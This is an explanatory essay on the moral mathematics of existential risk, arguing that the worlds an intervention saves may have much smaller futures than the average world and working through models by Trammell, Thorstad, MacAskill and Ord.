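# Do averted catastrophes mostly save worlds with short futures? Risk reduction and the expected size of the future that survives

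## Why might a world saved from catastrophe have a smaller future than the average world?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys nearly all the value its future could have had. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts. Some philosophers argue that lowering the chance of such an event is among the most valuable things anyone can do, perhaps astronomically more valuable than work on poverty or global health, because humanity would lose so much. Our species might last for millions of years, in which case nearly all the people who will ever live have yet to be born.

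The argument usually comes with a calculation, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and that nobody ever settles space or creates digital minds. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose someone lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in a hundred million. Multiply the two:

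10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10⁸ lives

The calculation yields a hundred million lives from a change in probability far too small to measure. Bostrom considers its assumptions conservative.

How dangerous the world is affects both how much risk someone can remove and how much future follows, but the multiplication treats these two numbers as independent. A very dangerous world has a lot of risk to remove, but it may also not last long after a catastrophe is averted.

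### The wrong average

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has an emergency rescue service. Nine hundred residents are healthy and have an average of 44 years left to live. The other hundred are gravely ill and have an average of four. The expected value of the years remaining for a resident picked at random is 40. (An expected value is an average that weights each possible outcome by its probability.) The service saves ten people a year, so a town official multiplies ten by 40 and estimates that it saves 400 years of life annually.

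But healthy people seldom collapse. Nine of the ten people saved were gravely ill and only one was healthy, so the service gained nine times four years, plus 44, which is 80 years in total. That is eight years per rescue, a fifth of the official's figure. Eight years is a conditional expectation, meaning an average over only those cases that meet some condition, here that the service saved the person. The official's 40 is correct as an average for the town, but it is the wrong number to multiply by ten. The average for those rescued is lower because they were not a random sample of the residents, not because the rescuers shortened anybody's life.

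The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the two quantities are uncorrelated, meaning that one does not tend to be higher or lower when the other is high. In the town, the need for rescue tends to be greater when fewer years remain, so multiplying the averages gives too large an answer.

There is only one humanity, and nobody now knows what kind of world it lives in. Perhaps dangerous technologies will turn out to be easy to control, or perhaps weapons will always stay ahead of defences. Each such possibility is a world type, meaning a way the world might be, given what we know, with its own present risk and its own future. We use the probability of each world type where the town example used headcounts.

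Per-century risk is the chance of existential catastrophe in a century, given that humanity has survived to the start of that century. Small differences in this risk compound. At 1% per century, humanity has about a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe over the next ten centuries, while at 20% it has about an 11% chance. Some estimates for this century are close to 20%. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe by 2100, and a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by that date among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference.

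Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, notes that Bostrom's product works only if the one chance in a hundred million is a chance of getting the entire billion years. Under a constant risk, even that small a chance of lasting so long requires a per-century risk below roughly two in a million. The 10¹⁶ lives therefore belong almost entirely to world types in which the risk is tiny or soon becomes so. World types with a 20% risk this century have far more danger to remove, but they have far fewer than 10¹⁶ lives ahead of them unless their risk later falls a very long way.

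### Trammell's point

In a November 2018 forum essay, *Which World Gets Saved*, the economist Philip Trammell grants that the future may have a large positive expected value, but argues that this doesn't settle its value *conditional on someone's effort having averted a particular catastrophe*. The conditional value is what matters to a person deciding whether to make the effort, and Trammell says it will vary with the kind of catastrophe.

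Trammell's illustration, which contrasts a peaceful human psychology with a violent one, is about how well the future goes. A reader who replied to the essay gave a version about how dangerous the world is. Suppose a programme against bioterrorism prevents human extinction. Then somebody must have been willing and able to kill everyone, and we should raise our estimate of how common such people are. More generally, if your effort prevented the disaster, the world is probably more disaster-prone than you thought. The programme stopped one attack with one technology, but other attackers and technologies remain. The reader concluded that, in such a world, defences against the malicious use of any technology might do more good than defences against today's biotechnology.

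The condition is applied at the planning stage. Someone weighing up a prevention programme asks in which possible worlds it would make the difference between survival and extinction, and then how large a future those worlds would have. This does not require observing whether the programme made that difference. The people running a successful programme may never learn that it succeeded, because the absence of a plague looks much the same whether or not anyone prevented one.

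Another reader of the essay wondered whether it was suspect to imagine only the worlds in which one's own contribution proves pivotal. It would be if those worlds were meant as a forecast of how things will probably turn out. But they are the right worlds to consider when valuing an action, because in all the others humanity either perishes despite the action or would have survived without it. The town official could also record the years that each of the 1,000 residents gained from the service, with a zero for nearly everyone, and the total would still be 80.

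### Ending sooner and going worse

A saved world may be worth less than the average world because it ends sooner, or because it lasts just as long but goes badly. These possibilities work differently, but people often conflate them because both come from the thought that a world close to disaster is probably in poor shape.

Thorstad briefly states the first possibility in a footnote about biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) had estimated what a $250 billion programme would achieve if it cut the risk of biological catastrophe by a hundredth of its starting level. They multiplied the number of such catastrophes expected each century by a separate estimate of the life-years at stake in one, which they put at 10¹⁶ by assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad objects that these two quantities are strongly and inversely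 correlated, because "risky futures hold fewer expected lives", and that a sound model has to estimate them together. (Thorstad also claims that separate estimates are safe only if the product never varies. A lack of correlation would be enough, but this does not rescue the estimate, because Thorstad's objection is that the quantities are correlated.) The error makes the programme look more cost-effective than it is.

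In *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), Trammell and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that a saved world may have a worse future without having a shorter one. They split the value of the future into the chance of surviving this century and the quality of what follows, which they call flourishing and measure against the best future humanity could feasibly reach. They argue that worlds in which somebody successfully raised the chance of survival were probably high-risk worlds, and that such worlds are "probably a shambles in other ways, too".

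MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely states. A well-run world faces a 2% risk of catastrophe and can expect 19% of the best feasible value if it survives. A badly run world faces a 38% risk and can expect 1%. Average flourishing across the two is 10%, but 95% of the catastrophe risk falls in the badly run world. Expected flourishing given a successful rescue is therefore only 1.9%, and raising the chance of survival is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average would suggest. The numbers are invented to show the mechanism. MacAskill and Trammell also assume that the chance of surviving later centuries, given survival through this one, is the same for all the actions they compare, so their discount reflects only the quality of the future. If badly run worlds also end sooner, the value of saving them is lower still.

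The two possibilities can weaken the case for preventing catastrophe to different degrees. As long as life in the saved world is good on balance, a short future can make the rescue less valuable but never harmful. Poor quality can make it harmful, as in the extreme form of Trammell's psychological example, where the violent future is worse than no future at all.

They also call for different replies. One early response to Trammell's essay held that we have little need to ask which world we are saving, because broad considerations already settle whether the long run will go well. It argued, for instance, that agents tend to seek what makes them happy and that pain is probably no easier to create than pleasure. Trammell agreed that careful analysis might support this view, but thought we still needed to do the analysis. Even if the response is right about the quality of the future, it has no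 bearing on how long the saved world lasts. That shorter future is the main subject from here on.

### How the idea developed

The idea that high risk means a short future predates Trammell's essay. In an unpublished manuscript, *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) described a simple and natural model on which the value of reducing the risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Adamczewski (2017) set out the model for a wider audience in *The expected value of the long-term future*. (A manuscript of January 2018 carries the name Thomas M. Sittler.) Ord later published the model in his book *The Precipice* (2020). When a reader of the forum post announcing Adamczewski's paper asked whether there was no earlier quantitative work of this kind, the only precedent anyone offered was Ord's manuscript.

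Adamczewski criticized what he called, following Ord, the trivial model, which multiplies the immense value of humanity reaching its full potential by the chance of avoiding extinction altogether. Bostrom's product has the same form. Adamczewski thought the model encouraged people to confuse the total risk of ever failing to reach that potential with the risk in the present century. People who do this credit a modest improvement in this century's odds with the whole of an enormous future, as though no later century could bring a catastrophe.

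His own model also assumes independence, as he acknowledges. It assumes that the number of people alive at a given time does not depend on whether extinction is near, and that the size of a population is unrelated to how good its members' lives are. The second assumption repeats the town official's mistake with different quantities. A commenter on the forum post objected to it, arguing that average quality in a large world should count for more than average quality in a small one.

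Thorstad built on both authors. His 2022 paper examines existential risk pessimism, his term for the view that risk this century is very high, say 20%. He argues that across a range of assumptions, pessimism doesn't strengthen the case for reducing the risk, though one would expect it to, and often makes the case much weaker, because there is less future to save. A revised version, *High risk, low reward*, appeared in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, and the paper on three mistakes followed up the argument in 2023.

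These models imply a short future without using Trammell's reasoning. In their basic form, they assume a single level of risk and calculate how long humanity can expect to last. Every world in such a model is equally dangerous, so averting a catastrophe gives no evidence about which kind of world one is in. Trammell's point depends on uncertainty about the level of risk, and it was not obvious from the earlier work. He reports that when he raised it with MacAskill and Ord, both said they had not thought of it. Estimating how much future a saved world has requires both the link between risk and duration and the fact that catastrophes are averted mostly where risk is high.

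A world can be in grave danger this century and still have an enormous future if the "time of perils" hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Some of the gravely ill people in the town might have had an acute infection. A patient who survives an infection may have as many years left as a healthy neighbour, while a patient with a failing heart does not, and it can be hard to tell them apart on the night of the rescue. The infection corresponds to the time of perils, the hypothesis that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level. Thorstad considers this hypothesis the best way to combine a high estimate of present risk with an astronomical value for reducing it, but he doubts that the evidence supports it.

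## Which average of the future should multiply a reduction in risk?

To total the years of life saved among patients with infections and patients with failing hearts, we multiply the number saved in each group by the years they go on to live, then add the results. We can value a reduction in existential risk the same way, with world types in place of patient groups and probabilities in place of headcounts.

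Each type of world i has a probability pᵢ of being the world we live in, a present risk rᵢ, and a surviving future Fᵢ. Fᵢ is the expected value of everything that follows, including the rest of this century, if the catastrophe now in question does not happen. Other catastrophes may still lie ahead in a dangerous world, and MacAskill and Trammell warn in a footnote to their essay that this makes it harder than one might think to raise the chance of surviving the century.

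Count extinction as zero. The expected value of the future is then

V = Σ pᵢ (1 − rᵢ) Fᵢ

where Σ means "add up over all world types". Now suppose an intervention lowers the risk in type i by dᵢ and changes nothing else. The chance of survival there rises by dᵢ, so the intervention gains

Σ pᵢ dᵢ Fᵢ

This is the average of d times F across the world types. Writing E for an average that weights each type by its probability, a standard identity splits it in two:

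E[dF] = E[d] × E[F] + Cov(d, F)

The usual calculation, E[d] × E[F], multiplies the average fall in risk by the average size of the future. It leaves out the covariance, Cov(d, F), which is the average across world types of d's difference from its mean times F's difference from its mean. The covariance is negative if the intervention removes the most risk where the future is small. It can also be positive, and MacAskill and Trammell mention one way that might happen with AI.

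The covariance involves d, the risk an intervention removes, rather than r, the existing risk. So a very dangerous world with a short future has no effect on the gain if the intervention can't reduce that world's risk.

The sum also assumes that a world of type i has the same prospects whether or not it needed rescuing. This is false for some interventions. When a reader of *Which World Gets Saved* asked Trammell what kind of case he had in mind, he discussed bunkers full of canned beans, which would save the world only after bombs had destroyed most of it. He called this an extreme case of his point, not the most general one. Fᵢ has to be the future of a few survivors in a wrecked world if the intervention is bunkers, but the future of an intact world if the intervention stops the bombs from falling.

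### Three averages

Dividing the gain by the average fall in risk gives the number that ought to multiply that fall:

saved-world mean = Σ pᵢ dᵢ Fᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ dᵢ = E[F] + Cov(d, F) ÷ E[d]

Each pᵢdᵢ is the probability that the world is of type i and survives only because of the intervention. So this is the average future over the worlds the intervention saves.

The prior mean is E[F], the average future over all world types. It equals the saved-world mean only when the covariance is zero.

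Someone might instead use the survivors' mean, the average over worlds that come through without our help. It weights each type by pᵢ(1 − rᵢ), so it favours the safe ones. This is the right average for asking what to expect if humanity reaches the end of the century unaided, and it can be very different from what you expect now. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* gives an example. Suppose you are unsure whether animals matter as much morally as humans, and whether anyone can build machines as clever as humans. Both questions depend partly on whether humans are special. If such machines would probably kill everyone, then survival is evidence that nobody can build them, and so that humans are special and animals matter less. With the post's numbers, assuming only that humanity survives lowers your confidence that animals matter equally from 59% to 34%.

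Survival alone can be evidence that the machine cannot exist, but a rescue would be evidence that it can, because nobody can avert a catastrophe caused by an impossible machine.

### The well-run world and the badly run one

MacAskill and Trammell's two equally likely states are small enough to work through completely.

| | Well-run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% |
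| Value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible one | 19% | 1% |

MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that a society in danger might also have poor prospects because the members of a society that needs rescuing probably coordinate badly and lack good direction, and the society may stay fragile long after it is rescued.

The prior mean is halfway between 19% and 1%, which is 10%. To find the saved-world mean, MacAskill and Trammell suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened had our intervention not succeeded. The chance of being in the badly run state and facing a catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19. For the well-run state it is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Together these make an overall risk of 0.20, and 0.19 ÷ 0.20 = 95%, so the news should make us 95% confident that our world is badly run. The expected future after a rescue is therefore

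0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 0.95% + 0.95% = 1.9%

The two halves of this sum happen to be equal, so although nineteen in twenty rescues save a badly run world, together they contribute only as much value as the remaining one.

The covariance formula gives the same answer. Suppose an intervention removes a tenth of the risk in each state. That is 0.2 percentage points in the well-run state and 3.8 in the badly run one, or 2 points on average. The usual method multiplies the average reduction, 2%, by the average F, 10%, which gives 0.2% of the best feasible future. In the well-run state, d is 1.8 points below its average and F is 9 points above its average. In the badly run state, the signs are reversed. The covariance is therefore −0.018 × 0.09, or −0.162%. Adding it to 0.2% gives a gain of 0.038%, which is 2% of 1.9%.

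MacAskill and Trammell do not work out the survivors' mean. Humanity survives unaided with probability 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 in the well-run state and 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31 in the badly run one. Those who come through should be about 61% confident that their world is well run, and their expected future is

(0.49 × 19% + 0.31 × 1%) ÷ 0.80 ≈ 12.0%

Multiplying a fall in risk by this figure would overstate the gain by a factor of more than six. The mistake is easy to make because the essay defines Flourishing as the expected value of the future given survival, which is strictly the survivors' mean, but uses the 10% prior mean in its example. Multiplying the 80% chance of survival by 10% gives an expected value of 8% for the future, but the two states actually give 9.6%.

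The prior mean here is a weighted average of the other two figures, so it has to lie between them. Worlds heading for catastrophe have a fifth of the probability, and their average future after a rescue would be 1.9%. Worlds that survive have the other four-fifths, and their average future is 12.0%. Weighting the two averages by these probabilities gives 10%.

### How an intervention spreads its effect

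MacAskill and Trammell's fivefold loss applies to only some interventions, because it depends on which worlds they make safer.

Their calculation assumes what they call perfect detection, meaning that the chance of learning that we averted a catastrophe equals the chance that one was coming. The intervention therefore stops every catastrophe in both states. The result would be the same if it stopped one in ten in each state. Both are proportional reductions, which remove the same fraction f of the risk in every world type, so dᵢ = f rᵢ and f cancels out of the saved-world mean.

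An equal absolute reduction removes the same number of percentage points from the risk in every world. Then d does not vary, so its covariance with F is zero and the saved-world mean is the full 10%. There is no penalty, even though the badly run world is still nineteen times as dangerous as the well-run one. An intervention against a hazard unrelated to how people run the world, such as an asteroid, might have roughly this effect.

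Each intervention in the next table lowers the overall risk by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%.

| What the intervention does | Points removed, well-run | Points removed, badly run | Saved-world mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only in the badly run state | 0 | 2 | 1% |
| Removes 5% of the risk in each state | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| Removes one point in each state | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Raises the chance of survival by the same factor in each state | 1.225 | 0.775 | 12.0% |
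| Works only in the well-run state | 2 | 0 | 19% |

The most valuable of these interventions does nineteen times as much good as the least valuable, though both reduce overall risk by the same amount. A forecaster who estimated only the overall risk before and after each intervention could not tell them apart.

The 12.0% row is the survivors' mean again, which people sometimes assume without doing this calculation. In the online discussion *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, one participant proposed that if we prevent extinction this century, we should by default spread the freed probability evenly over all the other futures. If "evenly" means in proportion to how likely those futures already are, this default gives the survivors' mean. But then the intervention has to remove more percentage points of risk in the well-run state than in the badly run one. It would have to eliminate more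 than half of the risk in the well-run state and only about a fiftieth in the badly run state. Few interventions are likely to work that way, so this is a poor default.

Proportional reduction is a more natural assumption, but it need not hold either. A safety inspectorate, for example, may work best where governments are already competent. If it removed 20% of the risk in the well-run state and 5% in the badly run one, the saved-world mean would be about 4.1%, and the usual multiplication would overstate the gain by a factor of about 2.4 instead of five.

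Some worlds may also be too dangerous to help. In a reply to readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill pointed out that assuming success excludes worlds where the problem is impossibly hard and worlds where other people would have solved it anyway. He took the second exclusion to mean that the remaining worlds are probably "pretty messed up". But the first exclusion raises the average prospects of the remaining worlds, since hopeless worlds presumably have the worst prospects.

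Suppose there is a third state, as likely as each of the others, in which the risk is 100% and the future would be worthless even if rescued. The prior mean falls to 6.7%. If the intervention removed the same fraction of risk in all three states, most of the futures it rescued would be worthless, and the saved-world mean would be 0.54%, about a twelfth of the prior mean. If the intervention has no effect in the third state, the saved-world mean goes back up to 1.9%, more than a quarter of the prior mean. The third state then still lowers the average fall in risk, but not the average value of a rescue.

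### A limit on the penalty

The penalty is the prior mean divided by the saved-world mean, or the factor by which the usual multiplication overstates the gain. Under proportional reduction there is a simple way to write it:

penalty = E[r] ÷ (E[rF] ÷ E[F])

The numerator is the average risk across world types. The part in brackets is also an average risk, but it weights each type by its share of the total expected value, pᵢFᵢ, instead of by its probability. In the example, the well-run state holds 95% of the value, so the value-weighted risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 38% = 3.8%. The ordinary average is 20%, and 20 ÷ 3.8 is about 5.3.

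If no future is worse than extinction, all these weights are zero or positive, and an average with such weights cannot be lower than its lowest member. The value-weighted risk is therefore at least as high as the lowest risk of any world type, which puts a ceiling on the penalty:

penalty ≤ average risk ÷ lowest risk of any world type

Here the penalty can be at most 20% ÷ 2% = 10, no matter how good the well-run future is or how poor the badly run one is. It reaches 10 exactly when the badly run future is worth nothing.

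The penalty can come close to 10 if the two worlds differ in how long they last. MacAskill and Trammell's percentages omit such differences, though they allow in a footnote that worlds where someone averts a catastrophe probably have a lower chance of surviving later centuries. Suppose the well-run world has a 50% chance of lasting, the badly run one has only a 5% chance, and a world that dies out later is worth roughly nothing. The surviving futures become 9.5% and 0.05%, the prior mean is about 4.8%, and the saved-world mean is about 0.5%. The penalty rises from 5.3 to 9.1, which is still under 10.

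The choice of average matters most when the futures at stake are very large. Suppose a well-run world can expect Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives and a badly run one 10¹⁰, equivalent to a billion people at a time for a thousand years, with the risks still at 2% and 38%. The prior mean is 5 × 10¹⁵ lives. Under proportional reduction, 95% of rescues save a world with only a thousand years ahead of it, but the saved-world mean is still about 5 × 10¹⁴ because the other 5% save a world with a billion years ahead of it. An intervention that lowers the overall risk by one chance in a hundred million therefore gains about five million lives, compared with the fifty million we would get by the usual method of multiplying by the prior mean. Averted catastrophes can thus mostly save worlds with short futures, while nearly all the value of averting them comes from the few cases that save worlds with long ones.

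The ceiling is reassuring only if the safest worlds still face a fair amount of risk. Suppose the well-run world faces a risk this century of one in a million instead of 2%. Worlds that safe may well have the longest futures. The average risk is then about 19%, and the ceiling rises to 190,000. The penalty is about 140,000, and the same reduction of one in a hundred million gains about 360 lives.

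There is no limit to how far the usual multiplication can overstate the gain if the intervention does nothing in the safe worlds, because it then no longer reduces risk by the same proportion in every world. Suppose an inspectorate monitors a weapon that only badly run worlds build. Every world it saves has 10¹⁰ lives ahead of it, so lowering the probability of catastrophe by one in a hundred million gains a hundred lives. If the well-run future were a thousand times larger, the usual multiplication would give an answer a thousand times larger, but the true gain would still be a hundred lives.

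Some people think most efforts to prevent extinction are like this. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that the only obvious effect of preventing extinction is to make futures of near-zero value less likely. Astronomically valuable futures need not become much more likely, and most of the freed probability would probably go to futures slightly better than early extinction. In the terms used here, dᵢ is close to zero wherever Fᵢ is enormous. Vasco Grilo defended a similar view in the discussion about ideal futures, partly by comparison with global health programmes, whose measurable effects seem to fade to nothing over years or decades.

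The comparison with health programmes is weak. Their effects can fade because the people they missed tend to catch up, but an extinct species cannot. Two futures can also differ greatly in value even if they start out nearly the same. A single launch order could be the only initial difference between a world that ends this year and one that lasts a billion years. The conclusion would still hold for a world that was going to perish soon from some other cause, and it would hold in general if only such worlds ever needed saving. The argument therefore depends on whether any world with a very long future is in real danger now.

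The ceiling also fails if some futures are worse than extinction. If the badly run future is worth −1% instead of 1%, and the well-run one 21% instead of 19%, the prior mean stays at 10% but the saved-world mean falls to 0.1%, a penalty of 100. With values of −2% and 22%, the prior mean is still 10% but the saved-world mean is −0.8%, so averting the catastrophe does harm on average. MacAskill and Trammell mention this possibility in a footnote, reasoning that worlds with high existential risk may also have a greater risk of astronomical suffering.

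### Is it legitimate to condition on success?

It may seem odd to plan as though we were 95% sure of living in a badly run world when we think the chance is 50%. Lukas Gloor, the reader who wondered whether imagining only the pivotal worlds was suspect, thought *Which World Gets Saved* itself hinted at this problem where it mentions evidential decision theory.

Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be, while causal decision theory ranks them by their effects. The two usually agree, but they differ when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. Many philosophers would reject the saved-world mean if using it required evidential decision theory.

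The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that separates what an agent can influence from what the agent cannot. It calculates an action's expected value in each possible state of the things the agent cannot influence, then averages those values using the states' plain probabilities. World types are states of this kind, since nobody now can choose how easy dangerous technologies are to control, but an agent may influence whether humanity survives the century. Subtracting Skyrms's average for doing nothing from his average for acting gives Σ pᵢ dᵢ Fᵢ, the sum at the start.

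Both states keep their probability of 50% in the sum. The 95% appears only when we divide the total gain by the average fall in risk. It is the share of rescues that take place in the badly run state, not the probability that the world is badly run.

Economists use similar reasoning about voting. Suppose a committee is choosing between two options, one of which is better for everybody, and some members know which one it is but you don't. Your vote matters only if it changes the result, and then you may well be cancelling the vote of someone who knew better. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer named this the swing voter's curse in 1996, and it can make abstaining the best choice even when voting takes no effort. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example with seven voters, each with a one-in-four chance of knowing the answer.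 In this example, an uninformed voter should abstain even if one option has a five-in-nine chance of being the better one.

Battaglini and colleagues then ran such elections with volunteers. Most behaved as if they understood the curse, though they didn't fully adjust for it. A voter who abstains for this reason considers only the case of a close election because the other cases make no difference to the choice, not because they have concluded that the election will be close.

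Existential risk seldom has a single identifiable deciding moment of this kind. A research programme or a treaty might lower the risk a little in every world type. Similarly, Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2014), in *The Marginal Voter's Curse*, studied elections in which the winning margin influences policy, so every vote shifts the outcome slightly. They found that uninformed voters again have a reason to abstain, because their votes dilute those of informed voters. The relevant quantity in both settings is the difference an action makes in each state, which can be small in all of them.

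Gloor's other doubt was practical. Gloor often used Trammell's reasoning to compare projects, but wasn't sure it had ever led to a useful conclusion, perhaps because the effects of new technologies are so hard to predict. This is a fair complaint about the inputs. In the example, the answer ranges from 1% to 19% depending on where the intervention works, and for a real intervention we may have little idea where that is. Using the prior mean doesn't avoid the difficulty, because it amounts to assuming that the covariance is zero.

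The two decision theories disagree about whether to count one's own choice as evidence about the world, which is a different question that Trammell also raised. Their formulas in *EDT and the Ostrich* differ in how they weight background states. The causal theory uses the probability of each state, while the evidential theory uses its probability given that one performs the action.

Even a small shift in those weights can far outweigh the effect of the intervention. The intervention that removes 5% of the risk in each state has a causal gain of 0.019% of the best feasible future. Suppose that well-run worlds are slightly more likely to produce people who launch such programmes, so that the chance of a well-run world is 50.5% if you launch one and 49.5% if you don't. The evidential theory, applied naively, then values the launch at 0.199%, about ten times as much. Nearly all the difference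 arises because launching is evidence that the world is well run, even though it doesn't make the world well run.

If people launch such programmes mainly in badly run worlds, the same one-point difference in the opposite direction makes the value of the launch −0.16%. Under the naive theory, it would then be wrong to launch a programme that makes every world safer. Trammell described the opposite mistake to a reader, explaining that an action could do more harm than good on average and still be good news about the world, so that it would be right under the evidential theory but not the causal one.

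Defenders of the evidential theory have a reply to cases like these. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) explains it with a standard example in which smoking does not cause cancer, but one gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, so a naive evidentialist gives it up for no benefit. A more careful evidentialist holds fixed whatever links the two, such as the gene or a craving that reveals it, and smoking is then no further evidence of cancer. Vassend still prefers the causal theory because of other examples. The same reply should usually work for catastrophe prevention. People who start a programme because they have read alarming reports have already taken those reports into account, so their decision gives them little further evidence about which world they live in.

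The disagreement may not disappear entirely. One reader of Trammell's essay asked why our choosing to restrain malicious people shouldn't be evidence that others will restrain them in future. Trammell declined to take a side, for fear of starting a big debate about decision theory. *The evidentialist's wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2019) argues that an altruist who is unsure between causal and evidential decision theory should hedge, and should therefore follow the evidential theory when the two conflict, even if the causal one seems much more likely to be right. Anyone persuaded by this would have to estimate what a choice is evidence for as well as what it causes. That would change the probabilities of the world types, but d and F would enter the calculation as before.

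Trammell also wondered about interventions that reduce risk very indirectly, such as a campaign to make people more cooperative. Such a campaign prevents a war only if it first changes people, and he asked how far that success should count as evidence of a good future. The ordinary sum can account for most of this. Suppose the campaign removes a tenth of the risk if it succeeds, and that it has a 60% chance of succeeding in the well-run state but only a 10% chance in the badly run one. On average it removes 0.12 percentage points of risk in the well-run state and 0.38 in the badly run one, and the saved-world mean is about 5.3%. That is nearly three times the figure for an intervention that works equally well in both.

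If the campaign has already taken hold, its success is ordinary evidence, and on either theory the chance that the world is well run rises from 50% to about 86%. The theories can differ only if one of the steps is a choice the agent has yet to make. A successful campaign might also make the future better as well as more likely. That benefit needs a separate term in the sum, because more cooperative people would improve every world that survives, including those that would have survived without the campaign.

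## How long does a saved world last if its risk never falls?

MacAskill and Trammell chose the sizes of the futures of their well-run and badly run worlds. To find out how much smaller a dangerous world's future should be, we need a model that calculates the size of the future from the risk. The simplest is Ord's, in which the risk never falls. Thorstad calls it the Simple Model.

### The Simple Model

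The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk, r, and that nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán lists three further assumptions that usually go with these: the intervention removes a fraction of the risk, it does so only in the present century, and the model counts time in whole centuries.

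Suppose humanity gets through this century. It has gained v, and it now faces another century exactly like this one, which it has a 1 − r chance of surviving. The surviving future, F, is therefore

F = v + (1 − r)F, which gives F = v/r

With a risk of 20%, a saved world can expect five centuries' worth of value, including the century it was saved in. Today we don't yet know whether humanity will survive the century, so we multiply by the chance that it will:

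V = (1 − r) × v/r = v(1 − r)/r

This is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% per century, and 999 at 0.1%. (v/r is the value of the surviving future, although Muñoz Morán prints it as the value of the world today.) Counting in years instead of centuries makes little difference. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.223% per year, which gives an expected duration of about 448 years instead of 400, because the years before a mid-century catastrophe now count.

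Individual worlds can last much less or much longer than these averages. Sittler, the name on the 2018 version of Adamczewski's paper, calculates that humanity would last 99 more centuries on average at a risk of 1%, and says that half of this comes from worlds lasting 69 centuries or less. The second claim isn't quite right. By the formula, half of the expected duration falls within the first 69 centuries, but many of the worlds that survive those centuries last much longer. Worlds that end within 69 centuries contribute only about 15% of the total. Even when every world faces the same risk, the long-lived ones contribute a disproportionately large share of the value.

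Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of survival rises by fr, and each unit of that chance is worth v/r, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out, so halving a risk of 20% and halving a risk of 2% are each worth half a century. At 2% there is ten times as much future to save, but the intervention is a tenth as likely to save it. In a passage that Sittler quotes, Ord concludes that either there is not much future to come or we can't make much difference to whether it comes, and that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

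One might object that halving a risk of 20% is much harder than halving a risk of 2%, so that we ought to compare a cut from 20% to 19% with a cut from 2% to 1%. *High risk, low reward* considers this objection on behalf of people who think the risk is high, and finds that it makes their position worse. If the intervention removes an amount of risk d, the gain is

d × v/r

Averting one percentage point of risk is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. The same reduction does more good in a safer world because the future it saves is longer on average.

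### When nobody knows the risk

Trammell's point comes in once we are unsure about r. Suppose that there are several world types, each with its own constant risk rᵢ, and that we don't know which one is ours. The future of each type is v/rᵢ. A proportional reduction removes f rᵢ from the risk in each type, so the total gain is

Σ pᵢ × f rᵢ × v/rᵢ = fv

The gain is fv in every type, so it is still fv on average. The average fall in risk is f × E[r]. Dividing the gain by the average fall gives

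saved-world mean = v ÷ E[r]

while the average future over all the world types is

prior mean = v × E[1/r]

These can be very different, because the average of 1/r depends mainly on the smallest risks. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.02% per century, and an intervention removes a tenth of it.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per century | 20% | 0.02% | 10.01% |
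| Surviving future | 5v | 5,000v | 2,502.5v |
| Percentage points removed | 2 | 0.002 | 1.001 |
| Gain | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The usual method multiplies the average fall in risk, 1.001%, by the average future, 2,502.5v, and gets 25v. The true gain is 0.1v, about 250 times smaller. Of every 1,000 rescues, 999 happen in the dangerous world and save five centuries each, while one happens in the safe world and saves 5,000 centuries, so the average rescue saves about ten centuries.

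With Bostrom's population of a billion, v is a billion lives of a hundred years. If the intervention lowers the average risk by one chance in a hundred million, the usual method gives about 25,000 lives, but the true figure is about a hundred. Bostrom's own multiplication gave a hundred million lives for a reduction of the same size.

Ignoring the uncertainty gives a better answer here than partly accounting for it. Putting the average risk of 10.01% into v/r gives ten centuries, which is the right multiplier for a proportional reduction in risk. Working out the future of each world type and then averaging gives 2,502.5 centuries, which is far too many.

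A comment on *The discount rate is not zero* draws a related contrast between a small risk that certainly exists and a larger one that may not exist at all. Say there is one chance in ten that some hazard is real, that it would carry an annual risk of one in a thousand, and that humanity would otherwise last a billion years. The average annual risk is one in ten thousand. If that were the known risk in every world, humanity could expect about 10,000 years. But since nine worlds in ten have no risk at all, the prior mean is about 900 million years. Work against this hazard can only save worlds where the hazard is real, and those can expect a thousand years. (The formula v ÷ E[r] gives too high an answer in this case, because it assumes that every world type has at least some risk to remove.)

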